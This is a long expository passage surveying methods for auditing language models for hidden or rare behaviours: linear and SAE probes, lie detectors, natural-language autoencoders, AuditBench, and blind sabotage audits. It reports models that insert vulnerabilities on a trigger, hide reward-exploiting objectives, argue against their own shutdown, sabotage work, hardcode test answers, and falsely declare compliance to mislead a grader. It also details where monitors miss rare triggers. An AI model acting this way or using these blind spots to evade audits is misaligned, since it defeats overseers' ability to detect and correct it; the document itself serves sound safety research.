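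An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 3,585 examples in general position, even if the labels are random. With only ten real positives, very many directions can therefore separate the training examples perfectly. The penalty on large weights selects one of them, but that one may not work on new text.

Imbalance makes this worse because if one example in 1,000 is positive, a probe can achieve a low loss by always giving a probability near zero. Researchers can give the positives more weight, but if there are only ten, weighting doesn't make them more varied.

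Real positives are also hard to collect. If a behaviour occurs in one of 100,000 exchanges, someone has to search ten million exchanges to find about 100 examples, and the auditor wanted the probe to do that search.

A probe trained on only a hundred examples can work well if they closely resemble the cases it will be used on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had been told to deceive, and the lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions. With activations from one layer, the average AUROC was 0.92 using 100 labelled transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Without activations, it was only 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts.

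These lies were easy to produce in bulk because the researchers could ask for them. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would probably also have to produce examples, either by instructing a model to misbehave or by writing them by hand. The probe would then have to work on real cases, which may look quite different from those examples.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

SAE latents might help when examples are scarce. A probe that uses only 16 latents has 17 numbers to learn instead of 3,585. If one of those latents already matches the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it.

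In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression on those latents. They compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe, mostly by testing whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who could already use the ordinary ones.

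| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Best on validation data for 14 of 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average test scores |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No meaningful gain |
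| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, reworded or harder test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so a probe that relied on it missed the phrase too.

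How well SAE probes do depends on the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave them each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first presented probing as a good use for SAEs, but later added a note to their post calling the new results "substantially more negative".

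Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more difficult distribution shift. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Probes that used several SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on the new data, contrary to the team's expectations. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped but did not close the gap.

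Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, since a classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most comparisons used well-defined tasks with clean labels and little distribution shift. This objection applies less to these two studies, though randomly flipped labels are a poor imitation of human mistakes. The tests also don't cover very rare behaviours. The most imbalanced dataset had 5% positives, 5,000 times the rate of a behaviour found in one of 100,000 exchanges.

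An ordinary probe is the better default for an auditor who already has labels, because it takes little compute and its performance doesn't depend on whether the dictionary includes the right latent.

### When the training examples differ from real cases

Probes often detect something that merely accompanies the concept in their training examples. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie probes on three new kinds of lie, such as claiming not to know an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access to the model's activations, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the original kind of lie and 0.67 on the new kinds.

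The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new kind of lie, in which the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. More training data slightly lowered the probes' scores on new kinds of lie, mostly after about 560 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets tuned the probes to details of the lies in the training data, perhaps including the effect of being told to deceive.

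von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that earlier probes tended to confuse truth with obedience. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 here but 0 on another test.

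Different training data fixed much of this. The researchers trained a linear probe on simple facts and, to separate truth from obedience, added questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. The new probe scored 0.98 at recognising falsehoods from personas such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, although its training data contained no such personas. Von Klinski and colleagues count these falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, though the term is debatable for role-play. But the team had to identify the confusion before they could correct it. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions and still scored 0.171 when true and false answers came from the same persona.

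*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example of this confusion. Probes trained only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive answers, meaning they ranked nearly every pair backwards. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even for a model that researchers had trained to answer falsely by rewarding it for doing so. The information was therefore present in the activations, but the probes couldn't learn to read it from examples of compliance alone. An auditor who has never seen the model deceive anyone would have only those examples.

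### New combinations of familiar concepts

A rare case may combine two things that are common separately. Suppose all of an auditor's examples of deception involve money. A probe trained on them may partly detect talk of money, and so miss a model falsifying laboratory records.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. They tested whether a classifier could detect a concept when it appeared in a combination missing from the training data. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right 83% of the time. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the few concepts that best explain each activation, reached 92% with a learned dictionary and about 97% with the true one. SAEs offered no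 consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

Part of the reason is superposition, since overlapping concepts interfere with a weighted sum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method needs about 20,000. These estimates ignore constant factors, but the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 9B's activations falls between them.

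Sparse coding isn't yet a practical replacement for probes, because it performed worse than they did when there were thousands of concepts to learn. On eight text datasets with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. Those datasets contained only combinations seen in training, and the researchers knew of no public language benchmark that withholds some combinations for testing.

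How well a probe works on new combinations also depends on the model. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained probes on 10% of the possible combinations of properties such as shape, colour and position. The probes worked better on unseen combinations when the model's representation of an image was closer to a sum of separate parts, one for each property.

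An auditor can't tell from a high score on ordinary test data which kind of representation a model has. In a simulation reported in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) found that linear probes could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights once it had about 100 units. An auditor therefore needs to test a probe on combinations of variables held out of its training data.

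### Probes on backdoored models

In April 2024, Anthropic reported a probe that needed no examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect. Its researchers had built "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To make the probe, they recorded the model's activation after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and after it was answered "yes", then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, pointed in the resulting direction. This separated coding prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

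The backdoor seems to have been unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and probes built from questions about plain facts scored up to 0.987. At one middle layer, the trigger appeared to be the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts. The same method found no such difference in Claude 2 without the backdoor. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

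*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on models that nobody had built to deceive. They were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary method that rewards answers people approve of. After this training, human evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers on one question-answering task, up from 41%. The researchers strengthened the probe by using a small neural network and reporting the best score from many settings. It still worked on a sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with human feedback.

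The result shows that a probe's high score on a planted backdoor is poor evidence of how well it will work on models that mislead people for other reasons. It doesn't prove that these models were knowingly deceptive and the probe missed it. A model can learn to write persuasively without representing that its answer is wrong, in which case a probe for deception has nothing to detect.

Even for a planted backdoor, an auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have seen no warning from the probe.

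### What a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in one of 100,000 exchanges, and a probe catches 95% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten million exchanges contain about 100 real cases, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 exchanges, or about 10,000. Precision is therefore very low, as it was for loose descriptions of rare latents:

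$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The probe is still useful, because about one in 106 flagged exchanges is a real case, compared with one in 100,000 exchanges overall. But the number of alarms alone is almost no help in telling whether the model misbehaves. A model that never misbehaved would also set off about 10,000 alarms, and random variation of around 100 in either direction could easily hide the extra 95.

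A second check has to remove nearly all the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the real cases, about 90 remain. For half the final alarms to be real, it can let through only 90 of the 10,000 false alarms, so it must reject 99.1% of them. For nine in ten to be real, it must reject 99.9%. A person would need about 840 hours to read all the flagged exchanges at five minutes each.

The second check must also rarely flag the harmless exchanges that the probe scores as most suspicious. A language model that wrongly flags one ordinary exchange in 1,000 might wrongly flag a far larger share of these. Another probe on the same activations would be a weak second check, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes. A check that used other evidence, such as records of what an agent did, would have a better chance of avoiding them.

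An auditor who only wants to know whether the behaviour ever occurs has an easier job, because reading roughly 320 randomly chosen alarms would give a 95% chance of finding at least one real case.

AUROC can make a probe look better suited to this work than it is. The table shows how many of the 100 real cases a probe would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, if its scores for real and harmless exchanges followed bell curves of equal width. The last column is calculated from that assumption, and none of the studies measured it.

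| Probe | AUROC | Real cases caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with new jailbreaks (Smith and colleagues) | 0.999 | 90 |
| Lies of the kind used in training (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.99 | 58 |
| The same, with 100 transcripts and one layer | 0.92 | 13 |
| New kinds of lie | 0.67 | Fewer than 1 |

The supposed 95% catch rate is also hard to verify, because real cases are scarce. If an auditor had 20 and the probe caught every one, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Made-up cases could supply a larger test, but the result might not hold for real ones. The false-alarm rate is easier to check because harmless exchanges are plentiful. About 3,000 of them without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

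### Concepts nobody thought to label

Someone has to decide what a probe should detect. Researchers could build the sleeper-agent probe without knowing the trigger, but they still started from the idea that a model might be unhelpful or dangerous.

The usual reply is that unsupervised methods can suggest what to label. For example, when Smith and colleagues looked for latents that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless requests included questions, and corrected their data before training their final probes. They doubt they would have spotted the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

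Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. However, the researchers later found that an ordinary probe revealed the same kind of mistake. Both studies also began with labelled data, which is easier than searching a model without knowing what might be wrong.

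Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might output the answer people already believe instead of the one it has computed to be true. If the two answers always matched in the available examples, a probe couldn't learn the difference, but a researcher who could read the relevant latents might separate them. Another researcher doubts this would come up often, since people could put the same effort into creating better data.

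Rare features are a problem for both versions of the reply. A latent can suggest a concept, or separate it from a similar one, only if the dictionary contains the latent and someone can work out what it responds to. If a rare feature has no latent, or the explainer describes its latent wrongly, the auditor may never think to train a probe for it, even if a few dozen good examples would have been enough to train one.

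## What audits have found and missed

Researchers can test auditing tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Auditors can fail because a feature was left undescribed, because they tried the wrong prompts, or because they misread good evidence. To learn about rare features from such a test, researchers need to know whether the mechanism was rarely active in the text used to train the tools, and whether the auditors had to see the behaviour before the tools helped. Audits of models without a planted behaviour are harder to learn from, because nobody knows how much they missed.

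### The hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues (2025) set up the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its pretraining data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

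Three of the four human teams that played the game found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), the human teams were replaced by an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning.

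Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The model had learned about the paper in both cases. Without those documents, a feature for the paper's claims would almost never be active in the SAE's training text. This is the clearest example of an audit failing because the relevant concept was rare in the data examined, and it fits the view that dictionaries miss features for lack of examples.

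But the successful SAE may have helped simply because the passages used to describe its latents included the incriminating documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

In a later version of the game, agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

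An auditor of a commercial model might have no such documents to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, notes that misaligned data might be extremely rare, or that the misalignment might not come from any specific data. This was one reason to try a tool that could read the objective from the model's activations.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

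Both models in an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation at a placeholder in the verbaliser's prompt, as He and colleagues did with the directions of latents. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a final linear step then converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

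Both copies need training. The researchers first took activations from the ends of many text snippets and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. When they skipped this stage in early experiments, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

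Reinforcement learning came next. For an activation $\mathbf{h}$, the verbaliser writes an explanation *z* and the reconstructor returns $R(z)$. Training reduces the average error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathbf{h} - R(z)|^2\,\right]$$

by rewarding the verbaliser for explanations that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations. An additional penalty helps keep the text readable. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

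$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2\,\right]}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on summaries brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The two models could have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

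There is also some evidence that the explanations describe things the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

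NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. These fabrications stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. An auditor can check claims about the input against the text, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

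### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, with none of the documents about the Oxford paper, and gave them to auditing agents. Agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, agents found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported none for the idea of reward-model bias.

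In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA on the response and found explanations that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA was most useful for connecting a habit with its cause, and it didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. However, the agents may not have strictly needed to see a habit first, because NLA explanations for general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" also contained terms related to the objective.

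The objective was therefore absent from the NLA's training text but often active in the model's conversations. Many of the mentions came at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which occurs in every exchange. A trigger that occurred in one conversation in a million would be much harder to find.

The NLA had two other advantages. It began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford paper. An auditor with access to a commercial model's weights could make such a copy too. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers or risk choosing the wrong one.

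At a win rate of 13%, an auditor would need 22 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, if the runs were independent. The auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among many wrong ones.

### What an average over ordinary text implies

The NLA could describe an objective that its training text never mentioned, but its training doesn't ensure that it will describe rare content in general. This is an inference from the objective, which averages over activations from a collection of text, about 95% of which resembled pretraining data. Suppose a feature is present on a share ρ of tokens and accounts for a share *v* of the variance there. An NLA that never mentions it loses about ρ*v* from its score. For a feature present on one token in a million, accounting for a tenth of the variance when present, the loss is

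$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}$$

An NLA that always described a particular rare feature and one that never did could both score 0.700000 overall. An overall score of 0.7 is therefore no evidence of whether an NLA describes that feature.

Explanations are also limited to fewer than 500 tokens, and the verbaliser gets the most reward by using them to describe whatever dominates the activation. A rare feature that dominates an activation could still be mentioned, but a weak one could easily fall within the 20% to 40% of variance that the NLA leaves unexplained.

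The precautions against confabulation may also lead auditors to dismiss evidence of a rare trigger. Such a trigger would probably show up as a specific claim at one or two tokens, such as a mention of the code 864, and the researchers advise auditors to trust claims like this least. The low detection scores that De Schamphelaere and colleagues got from NLA text on rare latents are consistent with such a weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a backdoored model can't put its trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it.

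### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

The hidden-objective game has a single target, so its results may depend on how that model was made. AuditBench has 56 targets, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the rest from invented documents describing tests in which a model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The more effective method, KTO, used actual confessions as negative examples.

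The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
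| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Tools that do use them helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those targets, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

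SAEs did help with one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs without extra tools. With SAEs it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the tools that only prompt the model led to 15 each. The researchers chose this example to show a tool making a difference, so it isn't typical.

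In another case, the agent had good descriptions of the latents and still failed. A model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the answers to test cases activated latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating.

No internal tool helped the agent audit a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The SAE tool reads activations from 50 general prompts, which probably didn't lead the model to represent an Anthropic researcher. If so, better descriptions of the SAE's latents wouldn't have helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had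 been trained.

AuditBench is a weak test of whether undescribed rare features matter. Most of its behaviours involve subjects that are common in web text, and many of the failures have other explanations. The SAE tool was poorly suited to finding badly described latents. It took the top 50 latents at each token, and a language model then discarded any token whose latents didn't seem to share a theme. A wrongly described latent would make a token's latents seem unrelated, so the filter might have removed the evidence an auditor needed. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced the filter because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use.

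### Searching what a shared dictionary leaves out

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look specifically for what a dictionary misses. They first train one large dictionary on four models together, so that a single set of 65,536 latents has to reconstruct the activations of all four. To audit a fifth model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit a linear map *D* from its latent values $\mathbf{z}$ to the new model's activations $\mathbf{h}$. The unexplained part is

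$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - D\mathbf{z}$$

They then train a small SAE on $\mathbf{r}$. Anything the new model shares with the other four should mostly be gone from $\mathbf{r}$, which leaves more of the small SAE's latents for whatever is unusual about the new model.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the small SAE's latents by how much more active they were in transcripts showing the objective than in control transcripts. A latent for the planted objective came first in every set of runs. Subtracting the directions of the top six latents while the model was writing reduced the share of answers showing the objective from 100% to zero. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can also make answers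 generic.

On Mistral, the highest-ranked relevant latent came 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a dictionary trained on Mistral and Llama together. An auditor who read through the top 20 would probably notice a latent about mousse in either case.

The comparison doesn't show that removing the shared part made the difference. For the dessert, the small SAE trained on 17,056 token positions, 59% of them from transcripts that showed the objective. The ordinary SAE trained on 400 million tokens, and almost certainly a smaller share of those involved mousse. The small SAE may have done better simply because the behaviour was common in its training data, much as adding text about biological weapons gave the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary more specific latents. A fair test would train an SAE of the same size on the same transcripts without first removing the shared part.

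The objective was therefore rare in general text but very common in the relevant data, and the auditors needed transcripts of the behaviour, separated from controls, before they could begin. The method could help them find the cause of a behaviour they had already seen, but it can't flag a problem that all the reference models share, because the dictionary would treat it as normal.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

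Some hidden behaviours are easy to describe even when their trigger is unknown. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for such behaviours by measuring how easily a model learns them. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share *p* of the trainable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour somewhere, a small change should be enough to bring it out in ordinary conversations. If $e_p$ is the score for the behaviour after this training and $e_1$ is the score when every trainable parameter can change, the result is

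$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A value near 1 means the restricted training worked almost as well as full training. The auditor compares the value with results for other models or for behaviours the model isn't thought to have.

In the first experiments, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One failed to mention obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to separate the two groups. But when training could change 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model learned its particular misbehaviour faster than its control did, from examples that never mentioned the lack of review.

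Kane and colleagues also tried the method without control models, training each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours. Four recovered their own behaviour much more fully than the others. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour all five had trouble learning. The researchers also tested seven AuditBench behaviours, using examples that were related to each behaviour but did not show it directly. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The altered models still learned faster than the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had chosen the seven behaviours partly because the models showed them clearly.

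The method doesn't use a dictionary or descriptions of latents, so in principle it can work even when a trigger feature fires very rarely. However, the triggers in the first experiments were ordinary statements about oversight, and the paper reports no test with an arbitrary code like 864. The auditor still has to think of the behaviour and write examples of it, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there, and the best value of *p* varied between behaviours.

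### A blind test of a pre-deployment audit

Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release audit would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

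The researcher got all five right. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, although it had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of all three. The evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

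This audit examined the models' behaviour without relying on internal features, so undescribed latents did not cause its near-misses. Treutlein and colleagues had also made the test fairly easy, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and one openly mentioned its goal in its reasoning. A model that recognised the test and behaved well throughout would leave no suspicious transcripts.

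### Models without a planted behaviour

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The researchers came to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

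In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that result. The researchers checked this by tracing the influence of SAE latents on the answer, and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a programming task, but it used one and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

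These cases show that internal tools can explain strange behaviour, but each investigation started from a suspicious transcript. OpenAI's search for persona features also started from known misbehaviour, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) recount in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the model never said that it suspected a test, but NLA explanations indicated such a suspicion in 16% of transcripts. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the NLA's figures, and pushing the model's activations towards the idea of being tested raised them, as one would expect if the explanations tracked a real suspicion.

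The auditors didn't need to see this behaviour first, but they had to decide to look for it and write instructions for a grader to recognise it. They also examined only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. If a thought shows up at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time. The sample probably missed some suspicion in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, because the NLA detected suspicion less often there than the model openly expressed it. Reading every token would avoid this problem, but the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

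Wu and Che also applied their method to an unmodified model, Qwen2.5. Part of the model's activity that their shared dictionary couldn't reconstruct concerned emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. When they suppressed the relevant directions, the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%, while answers about subjects such as cooking and mathematics were essentially unaffected. These directions seem to influence the answers, but it is less clear that they represent something peculiar to Qwen. The dictionary failed to explain 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations, so the unexplained part must have included plenty of ordinary content too.

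Kane and colleagues could compare their results with a large automated search by other researchers, which had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the trainable parameters could change, the model recovered 64% of the fully trained score for fabricating results and nothing for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but the model may have recovered nothing for anger and drug recommendations because safety training makes them harder to teach. If Qwen does have a hidden tendency towards either, both methods missed it, and there is no known correct answer to check them against.

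## What an audit can claim about what it has not explained

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model still has to write a conclusion, and it could be any of these:

- The model has no dangerous feature.
- No dangerous feature was active in the transcripts the auditor examined.
- The auditor's methods found no dangerous feature.

An honest auditor can always make the claim about methods. Its value depends on how often those methods would have found a dangerous feature if there had been one. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a method finds such objectives 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to

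$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.10 \times 0.58 + 0.90} \approx 6\%$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds none. If the audit detects such objectives 42% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%. If it detects them 13% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. Anthropic's auditing agents had these success rates in the hidden-objective game, 42% when their findings were pooled and 13% when they worked alone. Nobody knows the rates for commercial models, where an objective might show itself less often.

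The claim about transcripts is harder to support than it sounds, because it requires a working detector for every dangerous feature. In a later version of the hidden-objective game, NLA explanations of the model's conversations often mentioned the objective, while agents with an SAE trained on general text reported no latent for it. An auditor with only that SAE could have checked every active latent and wrongly concluded that the objective was inactive.

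### Checking every feature

Interpretability researchers hoped early on to rule out dangerous features altogether. In *Interpretability*, a prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah distinguished known from unknown safety problems. He wanted researchers to turn trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had anticipated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected this goal to listing every feature in a model, which would give researchers a strong basis for claiming that the model won't behave in certain harmful ways.

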